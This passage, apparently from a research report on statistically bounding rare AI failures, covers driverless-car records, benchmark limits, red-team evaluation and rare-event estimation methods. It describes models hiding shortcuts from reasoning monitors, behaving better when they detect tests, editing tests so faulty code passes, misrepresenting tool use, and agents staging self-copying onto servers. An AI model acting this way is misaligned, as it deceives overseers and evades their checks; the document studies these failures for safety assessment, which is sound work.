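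A safeguard outside the model can still make some actions impossible. Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, gives the example of a customer-service agent (a model that can carry out actions) that must not restore a phone line once its records show that the contract has ended. A separate program can enforce this rule by checking every command before it runs, much like the interlocks on the Therac-20. If no such program can block a behaviour, a developer can claim at most that it has not occurred or that its rate is below a stated bound.

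### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the strongest case for applying the usual reasoning to AI. They too rely on trained models and meet situations nobody listed in advance, but people notice when a car injures someone, and every mile counts as exposure.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculates how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. In 2013 there were 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than this, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode when the report was published. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover the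 275 million miles. Measuring a death rate of this size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths, and the same fleet would need 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show that the cars were safe before they went on sale.

Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's first calculation. It reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It also reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, three instead of about 58. Chance could plausibly explain that last difference only if Waymo's estimate for human drivers were more than seven times too high.

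Outside reviews mostly agree. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied about 50 million of these miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers overall, but a higher rate than for human drivers in Austin, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examined 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind.

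#### What the record shows about deaths

At the national rate for human drivers, about three deaths would be expected in 271.3 million miles. If Waymo's record over that distance contained none, the 95% upper bound on its rate would be 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, which is just short of showing that its cars do no worse than human drivers.

The record contains at least one fatal crash. Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks such incidents, describes a crash in San Francisco in January 2025 in which a car going about 95 miles per hour hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a man died. If this was the only fatal crash, the bound is 1.75 per 100 million miles. If all three serious crashes were fatal, it is 2.9. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have at most one death over this distance about one time in five. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a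 statistically significant result on deaths. The comparison is also rough because the national rate includes rural roads and freeways, while Waymo's figures cover only city streets.

The San Francisco death counts as a failure if the claim is that nobody has died in a crash involving a Waymo, but not if the claim is that Waymo's software has never caused a death.

A definition can also exclude a serious crash. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101, where it stopped in the right lane. Understanding AI reports that a car steering around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Waymo's comparison would exclude this crash both because it happened on a freeway and because nothing touched the Waymo. The second exclusion is reasonable because police data on human drivers also leave out vehicles that were not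 touched.

Waymo also pools the miles from all its software versions, because separating them would weaken the statistics. Its record therefore describes the service over several years rather than its current software. Before releasing a new version, Waymo relies on tests and a separate safety argument.

### Which conditions hold for a language model

| Condition | Driverless taxis | Language models |
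|---|---|---|
| Independent trials | Mostly, though one fault can affect many cars | Roughly, for separate conversations, but not for messages within one conversation |
| Stable operational profile | Partly: known streets, until the service expands | Seldom: people keep finding new uses |
| Unchanged system | No: the company updates the software | No: developers and customers change the model, its instructions and its tools |
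| Clear definition of the event | Yes, for injuries and deaths | For some behaviours |
| Full detection | Nearly, for injuries and deaths | Unknown for most behaviours |

*Independence* is a problem mainly in tests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examines evaluations in which testers try to get harmful answers out of a model. Test writers often produce many prompts by rewording a few templates, and the model tends to handle all the prompts from one template in the same way. As a first approximation, Kaur divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, a set of 520 prompts is worth about 153 independent ones. If no prompt gets a harmful answer, the upper bound on the failure rate is then about 2%, rather than the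 0.6% that 520 independent prompts would support.

Developers don't always make clear what they counted as a trial. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on an early model, Claude 2, which gave five answers to each of 328 prompts. Four prompts, or 1.2%, produced at least one answer judged harmful. The risk to users depends on the rate per answer, but the report doesn't give the number of harmful answers among the 1,640.

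The *operational profile* of a test can differ greatly from that of real use. Kaur compared two popular sets of test prompts with 9,089 real user queries. On a measure of similarity in wording, the test prompts scored about 0.18 against one another and less than 0.06 against the real queries. The queries came from ordinary users, so the test prompts may still resemble what attackers send. But without evidence linking the test prompts to real use, a test with no failures bounds the failure rate only for prompts like those in the test.

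An *unchanged system* means more than an unchanged model. Huang defines a deployed agent as the model together with its instructions, policy documents, tools, permissions and environment, and notes that changing any of these may change how the agent behaves. A chatbot that can only write text may have a long clean record, but it could not have deleted anybody's files in that time. Once a customer gives the same model access to a file system, exposure to that failure starts from zero.

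Changing the definition of the event can change the measured rate even if the model stays the same. Deleting a customer's database without permission is a clear event, but whether advice is harmful is a matter of judgement, and a stricter judge will find more harmful advice in the same answers. A report that gives a bound on the rate of harmful answers should therefore also state the scoring rule.

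#### Detection

Many AI agent failures leave the final result looking correct. Huang analysed 456 runs of a benchmark in which agents help simulated telecoms customers. The benchmark's own check, which looks at the outcome, flagged 231 runs as failures. But it passed a run in which the agent restored a line after reading that the contract had ended. Huang added a check of the company's rules, a check of the facts behind each action, and a monitor that looks for early signs of failure. All four together flagged 407 runs. Some of the extra flags may be false alarms, but an assessor who relied on the outcome check alone would have missed many broken rules. Huang doesn't treat the 49 unflagged runs as evidence that the agent complied.

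The sensitivity of a search can also fall without anyone noticing. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. Suppose that, during training, a developer penalises a model whenever its written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut, such as editing a test so that faulty code passes. The model may then take fewer shortcuts, or it may take just as many and mention fewer of them. If it took 100 shortcuts before the training and mentioned 80, then took 100 afterwards and mentioned 30, the sensitivity of a search through its reasoning would have fallen from 0.8 to 0.3.

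Anyone who counted only the shortcuts the model mentioned would conclude that the training was working. To see the problem, the developer would need to detect shortcuts without relying on the model to mention them. Otherwise, the developer would keep using the old figure for search sensitivity and calculate a bound that was too low. *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi's commentary on the safety documents for Google's model of that name, reports that the model can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive, though it then performs worse on hard tasks.

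### Users who search for failures

Nobody at the hospital in Tyler wanted the Therac-25 to deliver an overdose, but some chatbot users deliberately seek answers that the developer has forbidden, and they share the prompts that work. A prompt that nobody would type by accident in ten billion conversations can appear in thousands of them the day after someone posts it online. The earlier record may be accurate, but it reflects an operational profile that no longer applies. Makers of ordinary software have the same problem with hackers, which is one reason a long record without a security breach is weak evidence that nobody can break in.

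Users who search for failures also make it harder to count trials. If someone sends a hundred prompts, adjusting each one in response to the last answer, the prompts are not independent, so Kaur counts them all as one trial. A second trial requires a different person to start from the beginning without knowing what the first one learned.

### Evaluation awareness

Some models can detect when they are being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. A model that detects a test may behave better than it would in real use, or hide an ability the testers are looking for. In that case, a test with no failures bounds only how often the model fails in situations it identifies as tests.

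More tests of the same kind cannot rule out a model that is safe only when tested. Suppose an assessor sees a 5% chance that a model is dangerous in real use but recognises and passes every test. A safe model would also pass every test, so a million clean results would not lower the 5%. They may even raise it slightly, because they rule out the possibility that the model is dangerous and would fail them.

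According to thezvi, evaluation awareness is much higher in Gemini 4 Argon, but the evidence on how much this affects the results is mixed. Recognising a test does not necessarily change what a model does. Assessors can reduce the problem by using records of real conversations, but they need a reliable way to find the failures in them.

### How often a one-in-a-billion behaviour appears

Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation in a billion. A test of 100,000 conversations would have a 0.01% chance of revealing it. How soon users would meet it depends on how many of them there are:

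| Conversations a day | Average time between occurrences | Expected occurrences in a year | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2.7 years | 0.4 | 31% |
| 10 million | 100 days | 3.7 | 97% |
| 100 million | 10 days | 37 | almost 100% |
| 1 billion | 1 day | 365 | almost 100% |

A small developer could truthfully say after a year that this behaviour had never occurred, while a large one with the same model would have hundreds of cases. The large developer also gathers exposure much faster than an aircraft maker can. At a billion conversations a day, three days without a case are enough to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a billion conversations.

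But someone has to establish that no failure occurred on those days, and for a widely used chatbot, this limits the evidence more than exposure does. If the developer checks a random 1% of conversations, the search sensitivity is at most 0.01, and the developer needs at least 300 days instead of three. An automatic monitor could check every conversation, but if it wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in a million, it would produce about 1,000 false alarms for every real failure, and tired reviewers might dismiss the real one too.

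### What a clean benchmark proves

Before release, a developer has no real conversations to check, so it must rely on tests. Kaur measures the strength of a clean test by its *likelihood ratio*, which is the chance of a clean result if the model is dangerous divided by the chance of one if it is acceptable. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, and the closer it is to zero, the stronger the evidence of safety.

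Kaur's main example is a set of 520 prompts, the size of a widely used benchmark called AdvBench. "Dangerous" means a stated harm rate, and "acceptable" means half that rate. The last column is for someone who began by thinking the two equally likely:

| Harm rate if dangerous | Chance of a clean result if dangerous | Chance if acceptable | Likelihood ratio | Probability of "dangerous" afterwards |
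|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 7.4% | 0.07 | 7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 77% | 0.77 | 44% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 97% | 0.97 | 49% |

A clean benchmark result is strong evidence against a harm that would appear in 1% of answers, so Kaur rejects the view that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless. The same result provides little evidence against a harm that would appear in 1 in 1,000 answers, and almost none if the rate is 1 in 10,000.

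Kaur then asks how rare a harm can be before no feasible benchmark can provide much evidence about it. If a developer can run at most 100,000 independent trials, and a clean result must at least halve the odds that the model is dangerous, the boundary is a harm rate of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 72,000. For rarer harms, Kaur recommends that developers stop asking for larger benchmarks, state that clean tests cannot certify the model for this harm, and name the other evidence they rely on.

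The boundary depends on what the developer compares. It is hard to tell a rare harm from one half as common. If the alternative were a model that never produced the harm, the boundary would be half as high, at about 7 × 10⁻⁶. If the developer wanted a tenfold reduction in the odds instead of a halving, the boundary would be 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ by Kaur's formula. None of these choices would lower the boundary to one in a billion with 100,000 trials.

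Kaur also finds that above a harm rate of about 1 in 750, a clean result on 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a single harmful answer. At a rate of 1%, for example, one would expect about five harmful answers, so finding only one is also evidence for the lower rate. One confirmed harmful answer still refutes any claim that the model cannot produce it.

Skilled attackers can provide much stronger evidence than fixed prompts. Suppose an attacker's campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall to a ninth of what they were. Kaur calculates that the same reduction would take about 4,400 clean prompts for a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, its failure reduces the odds by only a third. Developers can measure the success rate against dangerous models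 by trying the campaign on a model known to have the dangerous ability, but Kaur finds that they almost never report the result.

### When an agent can try again

For an agent, the dangerous event may be a long task, such as setting up its own servers and copying itself onto them. Complete successes are rare, so testers divide the task into stages, prepare the situation at the start of each stage, and let the agent try from there. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calls it a clean sheet when every attempt fails.

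In real use an agent may get many attempts. The paper therefore asks how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%. Its example uses results that Phuong and colleagues published in 2024, in which each of two early Gemini models failed all ten attempts at each of four stages. An attempt here means one try at one stage. At 97.5% confidence, the answer depends on what a failure costs the agent:

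- If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the clean sheet covers 169 attempts. A computer-assisted proof extends this to 185.
- If the agent keeps each stage it has passed, the clean sheet covers only 10 attempts.

Suppose the agent has the same chance of success, p, at every stage. The chance of 40 failures in a row is (1 − p)⁴⁰, which falls to 2.5% when p is 8.8%, so the record can't rule out a success rate that high. An agent that loses all its progress when it fails needs four successes in a row. At that rate, any four consecutive attempts all succeed with probability p⁴, or about 1 in 16,600. Such a run could start at 166 places in 169 attempts, so the total chance is just under 1%.

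An agent that keeps its progress needs only four successes in total. At the same 8.8% success rate per attempt, it has about a 0.8% chance of getting them in 10 attempts and more than a 1% chance in 11. In 169 attempts it would almost certainly finish. An agent that can save its work to a file may therefore be much more dangerous than one that cannot, even though both have the same test record.

Both figures assume that, at every point in real use, the agent's chance of passing a stage is no higher than it was from the testers' prepared starting point. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the *transport assumption*, and the test cannot check it. An agent that has reached the third stage through the earlier ones may have learned something on the way that the prepared situation did not include. It may also get better with each attempt, or find a route that skips a stage, which the model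 behind the figures does not allow.

Success at different stages can also have a common cause. Suppose that on 8.8% of the computer systems an agent might enter, a careless administrator has left the passwords in a readable file, and that the agent passes all four stages on those systems and none on the others. Tests of single stages on randomly chosen systems would show a success rate of 8.8% at each stage. Multiplying the four rates would give about a 1 in 17,000 chance of passing every stage, but the true chance would be about 1 in 11. Multiplying the failure rates of Knight and Leveson's student programs was misleading for a similar reason.

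## Can the rate of a dangerous AI behaviour be estimated before it is seen?

Passing a test is weak evidence that a model will not cause very rare harms, so researchers have looked since 2025 for ways to learn more from each test than whether the model passed. When a model refuses a request, the probabilities it assigns to other replies can show how close it was to complying.

A language model's overall failure rate averages its chances of failure on different prompts. If D(x) is the share of all prompts that are prompt x, and p(x) is the chance that a reply to x shows the behaviour, then:

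overall rate = sum over all prompts of D(x) × p(x)

Some researchers estimate the overall rate for a chosen distribution of prompts, and others estimate p(x), the rate for a single prompt x. A developer who studies only one prompt might establish that the model gives dangerous advice in one reply in a billion, and never learn that it does so in one reply in ten to a different prompt.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

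In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call p(x) the *elicitation probability* of a query. They measure it for a few hundred queries and extrapolate the pattern of the largest values to many more queries.

For one fixed dangerous answer, they multiply the probabilities that the model gives to each successive word of that answer. This can reveal a chance of one in a billion without anyone having to wait for the answer to appear. The forecast then takes three steps:

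1. Convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
2. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the statistics of rare extremes such as record floods, suggests that ln S(ψ) is close to a straight line, aψ + b, when scores are high. The slope a is negative. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores.
3. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Setting S equal to 1/n gives the scaling relation:

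−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k), where k = −1/a and C = e^(b/a)

Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. A tenfold increase in queries has shrunk the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If each further tenfold increase also shrinks it by a third, one query in 10,000 will have an elicitation probability above 0.2%, one in 100,000 above 1.7%, and one in a million above 6.5%. A developer who sent 1,000 queries and read one reply to each would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

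#### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. From 100, 500 or 1,000 of these queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, this rose to 86%.

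The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If 72% of them missed by less than one order of magnitude, the rest must have missed by more than three on average. Most of these large misses were probably in forecasts of tiny probabilities, because the average difference between forecast and true value was less than two percentage points. About a third of the forecasts were too low.

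Forecasts of how many queries would exceed a given elicitation probability were better, off by a factor of six or seven on average. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the queries, was off by a factor of 2,000 or more, because the curve mostly describes ordinary queries and the risk comes from unusual ones.

The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. Jones and colleagues put these questions to a model under 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as to act as a sales or medical assistant. On questions where no instructions in the small sample made the dangerous answer the more likely one, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that what a model picks from a list may differ from what it does when it can act.

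#### How an extrapolation can be too low

The ten highest scores may come from the wrong kind of query. Suppose one query in 50,000 contains an unusual phrase that makes the model comply. A sample of 1,000 queries has only a 2% chance of including such a query. If it includes none, the line describes only how the model responds to queries without the phrase.

Checking only for a fixed answer also leads to underestimates, because a model can give the same dangerous information in many different words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 queries and looked for a telling keyword anywhere in each reply. Their predictions of when the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half were correct 75% of the time.

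The researchers' longest extrapolations covered about three orders of magnitude. The researchers suggest that forecasting for billions of queries needs only slightly more extrapolation, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion covers six orders of magnitude. Nobody has shown that the line stays straight that far.

### Replaying real conversations

A forecast from invented queries is of limited use if real users ask for different things. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI uses past conversations instead:

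1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Have another AI model, the grader, count the replies in each listed category of misbehaviour.
5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare.

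The forecast rate for a category is close to the proportion of replies the grader flags. If it flags k of n replies, the forecast is (k + ½)/(n + 1), so 12 flagged replies in 100,000 give a forecast of 12.5 per 100,000. The added half keeps the forecast above zero when the grader flags nothing, but it is only a convention. With no flagged replies in 100,000, the forecast is 0.5 per 100,000, while the 95% upper bound is 3 per 100,000.

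Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories, including hateful content and deceiving the user about tool use.

#### How close the forecasts came

Across 60 forecasts, 20 for each of three releases, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. In 13 cases, the rate of a category of forbidden content changed by at least half between releases. The replay correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, while OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts chosen because earlier models handled them badly, correctly predicted 7.

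A high correlation partly reflects stable differences between categories, because some misbehaviour is always much more common than the rest. Assuming that rates would not change also produced a good forecast. Before looking at the results for GPT-5.4, the team registered the hypothesis that its forecasts would be more accurate than this assumption, and the results did not support it. The replay did better in 11 of the 20 categories but not on the overall score. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by at least half, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

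The team had also predicted that the replay would estimate rates better than the usual test. The replay did better in the final analysis, but they had corrected errors in their data after seeing the outcomes, so they do not treat the result as confirmation.

The largest error was for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this gap to differences between the simulation and the real service. They calculate that if the simulation had reproduced the service perfectly, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold.

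#### Do models recognise the replay as a test?

Replaying real conversations removes most of the signs that a model is being tested. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of conversations from each ordinary evaluation as tests, but only 5.4% of real ones. In evaluations of dangerous tendencies, the model's reasoning mentioned being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use. On these two measures and a third, the rates for replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real use.

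A test is harder to pass off as real use when the model acts as an agent, because the model may ask to read a file or contact a website. Letting an unreleased model actually do this could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. For coding work inside OpenAI, the researchers had a second model make up what the files and websites would return. At first, a judge comparing a real session with a simulated one mistook the simulated one for real 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the second model the original conversation, a copy of the code and other aids, the rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce.

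#### Looking for misbehaviour that nobody has listed

The team also registered the hypothesis that no new, unlisted kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 would reach about 0.003% of ChatGPT traffic. A search of roughly 700,000 real replies after release found none, which is consistent with the hypothesis.

The threshold comes from a calculation like the one for a clean record. Williams and colleagues assumed that their search would find any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times, and that there were at most ten such behaviours. They allowed a 5% chance of missing any of them, or 0.5% for each. A behaviour that appears 20 times on average in 700,000 replies, a rate of 0.0029%, has a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times.

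The threshold depends heavily on the assumed sensitivity of the search. If the search could recognise a new behaviour only after 50 appearances, the threshold would rise to 0.01%. The evidence that it is sensitive enough comes from one case. The search would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model where that behaviour first appeared, but calculator hacking was fairly common.

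Even if a result correctly places a behaviour's rate below the threshold, many failures can still occur. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a behaviour with a rate just below the threshold would appear about 70,000 times a day.

#### What the replay can miss

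A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. The sample also left out business accounts, the coding product Codex and conversations with attached files, so it contained little evidence about failures that happen mainly in those cases.

Williams and colleagues used the same grader for the forecast and the later count, so grader errors could go unnoticed in every category. If the grader detected only half of all deceptive replies, both figures would be half the true rate and would still agree. The correlation of 0.91 therefore shows how well the replay predicts what the grader will find, but not what share of actual cases the grader detects.

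### Importance sampling

Rare-event estimation, which engineers have long used for problems such as structural collapse, deals with failures too rare for ordinary samples. In *importance sampling*, researchers deliberately make the event more common, then correct for having done so. They draw N cases from an altered distribution Q instead of the real distribution P, and calculate:

estimated rate = (1/N) × sum of f(x) × P(x)/Q(x)

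Here f(x) is 1 if case x is a failure and 0 otherwise. A failure that the researchers have made 25 times as common counts as one twenty-fifth of a failure.

Suppose a maths problem contains one of 50 equally likely fractions, and a model gets the problem wrong only when the fraction is 2/7, and then only one time in 20. The true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, so 1,000 ordinary trials would produce about one failure. If researchers instead use 2/7 in half of the 1,000 trials, they will see about 25 failures. Each failure is given a weight of (1/50)/(1/2) = 0.04 to correct for using 2/7 more often than normal, so the estimated rate is 25 × 0.04 / 1,000, or 1 in 1,000.

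Suppose that the model fails just as often on 3/11, and nobody has noticed. The true rate is then 2 in 1,000. But 3/11 now appears in only about ten of the 1,000 trials, so there is a 60% chance that it causes no failures. The researchers would then report half the true rate, and their 25 or so consistent failures would make the estimate look precise.

#### Over prompts

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to school maths problems. It estimated failure rates over prompts made from templates, each with about 100,000 versions differing in names and numbers. To reduce random slips, it took a majority vote among several answers to each problem and counted a failure only when the vote was wrong.

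The failures were highly concentrated on particular names and numbers. On one template, about 82% of failures by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. Kim and colleagues therefore sampled problems, noted which names and numbers appeared in the failures, made those more likely in the next round, and repeated this ten times. In the best case, the method needed 1/156 as many trials as ordinary sampling for the same precision. No other combination of model and template had more than an 18-fold reduction, and some had almost no reduction.

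"Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000. Most of the failure rates that Kim and colleagues measured were far higher, such as 0.025% for gpt-oss-20b on one template. For some combinations they found no failures for the method to learn from, so they used the ordinary upper bound for a record with no failures, which is about 1 in 190,000 after a million trials.

Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton had posed a more general problem, *low-probability estimation*, which is to estimate the probability that a model's most likely next token (a word or piece of a word) is a particular one when prompts are drawn at random from a specified distribution. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, retested Wu and Hilton's methods on very small models, with probabilities from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in a billion.

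Two of the methods use importance sampling and search for prompts that produce the target word. For the rarest words, they often found no such prompt and returned an estimate of zero. A third method works with *activations*, the internal numbers from which the model calculates its next word. It splits each activation into two parts and recombines parts from different prompts, so 1,000 prompts yield a million combinations. This method avoids estimates of zero, but it treats the two parts as independent when they may not be. Its estimates for the rarest words were usually too high.

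#### Over replies to one prompt

An AI agent given harmless instructions might delete a database only after an unlucky series of word choices. Yang, Mittal and colleagues estimate how often such an event occurs among a model's possible replies to a single prompt (*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, 2026). They train a copy of the model to produce the event more often, sample the copy's replies, and weight each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy.

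The weight of a reply is the product of the weights of its words, so small differences build up quickly. If the copy gives each word of a 20-word reply half its original probability, the weight of the whole reply is 2²⁰, or about a million. Yang and colleagues therefore penalise the copy for moving too far from the original. Their formula for the variance of the estimate shows why:

variance = (μ²/N) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r]

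Here μ is the true probability, N is the number of replies, and r is the share of the copy's replies in which the event occurs. χ² measures how unevenly the copy boosts the different ways the event can happen. If r is one half and the boost is perfectly even, 128 replies give a typical error of 9%. If χ² is 100 instead, the typical error rises to 125%.

The method can start without an example of the event, but it needs a *surrogate*, a measurable quantity that tends to rise as the event becomes more likely. For database deletion, the surrogate could be the probability that the agent issues a delete command, even if most such commands would fail for lack of permission.

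Yang and colleagues tested the method on more than 300 events, mostly the appearance of a particular token somewhere in the reply, using models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, counting the work of training the copy. With the smaller model and 128 replies per estimate, 95% of the estimates for these events were within about a factor of 16 of the true value.

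The estimate will usually be too low if the surrogate leads the copy towards some ways of producing the event and away from others. For example, an agent might destroy a database by deleting it or by overwriting it, and a copy trained to issue delete commands could become less likely to overwrite it. The sampled weights would look stable because the replies that overwrite the database, which have the largest weights, would almost never appear in the sample. Yang and colleagues warn that stable weights cannot prove that the copy has covered every way of producing the event.

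### Splitting a rare event into steps

A one-in-a-million event may consist of six steps that each have a one-in-ten chance once the previous step has happened. *Splitting* methods estimate these larger chances separately and multiply them:

P(event) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 given step 1) × … × P(event given the last step)

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses splitting in a system called RareTrap, which estimates the probability that a random prompt will produce a reply that goes on far too long or keeps repeating itself. The prompts are strings of 40 tokens chosen at random by a fixed procedure based on a small *surrogate model*. RareTrap needs only a model's replies, so it works on commercial models whose internal workings are secret.

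One run measured how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 would produce a reply of at least 20,000 tokens:

1. Of 1,000 random prompts, the most productive tenth led to replies of at least 878 tokens.
2. RareTrap made small changes to those 100 prompts until it had 1,000 prompts that passed 878 tokens. The top tenth of these reached 1,719.
3. It repeated this from 1,719 tokens, and the top tenth reached 8,118.
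4. Of 1,000 prompts that passed 8,118 tokens, 335 reached 20,000.

The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. The run used 3,700 prompts, and that many ordinary random prompts would have produced about one such reply.

Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap with ordinary sampling in four cases. In each case, the average of five RareTrap runs fell within the 95% confidence interval from ordinary sampling. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities those comparisons covered.

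Splitting fails when nothing in the intermediate steps indicates that the event is getting closer. The Therac-25 behaved just as safely with its set-up counter at 255 as at 100, so a method that kept the most dangerous-looking runs could not have picked out those in which the counter was about to return to zero. Similarly, if a model misbehaves only after a particular password, a prompt one letter off may look completely harmless. RareTrap would then be as likely to discard the prompts nearest to the password as any others, and would probably report a rate that was too low.

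#### Splitting inside the model

Parulekar and Liu apply splitting to a model's activations. At each step they keep the activations that bring the target word closest to being the model's first choice. Their estimates were less biased than those from Wu and Hilton's activation method, but they varied more from word to word. Some estimates were far too low because the simplified distribution they assumed for the activations did not match the real one in its rarest regions.

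Liu and colleagues estimate the rate of toxic replies to one prompt by splitting, which means copying some replies and dropping others while the model is still writing them. Suppose a model has started 1,000 replies, each with a weight of 1/1,000, and ten of them look as if they may turn toxic. The method copies and drops replies until it has 500 of each kind. The 500 harmless-looking ones now share a weight of 0.99, and the 500 suspicious ones share 0.01, or 0.00002 each. If three of the suspicious replies end up toxic and none of the others do, the estimate is 0.00006. Ordinary sampling with 1,000 replies could not give an estimate between zero and 0.001.

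This estimate is *unbiased*, meaning its average over many runs equals the true probability, but a single run can still be badly wrong. For one story prompt with a true rate of about 1 in 80,000, one of the best versions of the method returned zero in 2.9% of runs, and the spread of its estimates was larger than their average. Ordinary sampling with the same number of replies, 14,336, would return zero about 84% of the time. When Liu and colleagues grouped the unfinished replies at random, the method returned zero in 91% of runs. It was still unbiased because the few other runs gave estimates far above the true rate.

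### Scoring an estimate of zero

Researchers who compare these methods must decide how heavily to penalize each kind of error. If they measure error by ratio, an estimate of zero has infinite error. Wu and Hilton avoided this by adjusting the estimates before scoring them, but the adjustment required the true probabilities, which nobody would have for a real hazard.

Parulekar and Liu propose a *proper scoring rule*, a formula under which the best strategy is to report one's honest estimate. For a true probability q and an estimate p, the penalty is:

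penalty = integral from q to p of (t − q)/(t + ε)^α dt

The small number ε keeps the penalty finite when p is zero, and α determines how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. If α is 1.5, the two are about equally bad. If α is 2, an estimate ten times too low is penalised almost five times as heavily as one ten times too high.

The choice of α changed which method did better. When overestimates and underestimates were penalised roughly equally, Parulekar and Liu's splitting method beat Wu and Hilton's activation method on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, Wu and Hilton's method won because its errors were mostly overestimates. A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release has good reason to prefer the heavier penalty on underestimates, since an overestimate leads to extra checks but an underestimate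 may lead to injuries.

### Can anyone check the estimates?

Someone has to define the behaviour before any of these methods can estimate its rate. OpenAI's replay includes a search for unlisted behaviours, but it can find only those that appear in the sample. Liu and colleagues tested what happens when the definition changes later. They used three methods to estimate how often a model wrote a very toxic story, then lowered the threshold for "toxic" and estimated the new rate from the same replies. The two methods based on importance sampling were within 8% of the true rate before the change but about 60% too low after it, because they had seldom sampled the milder stories. The third method, Liu and colleagues' own weighted replies, gave estimates within 15% of the new rate.

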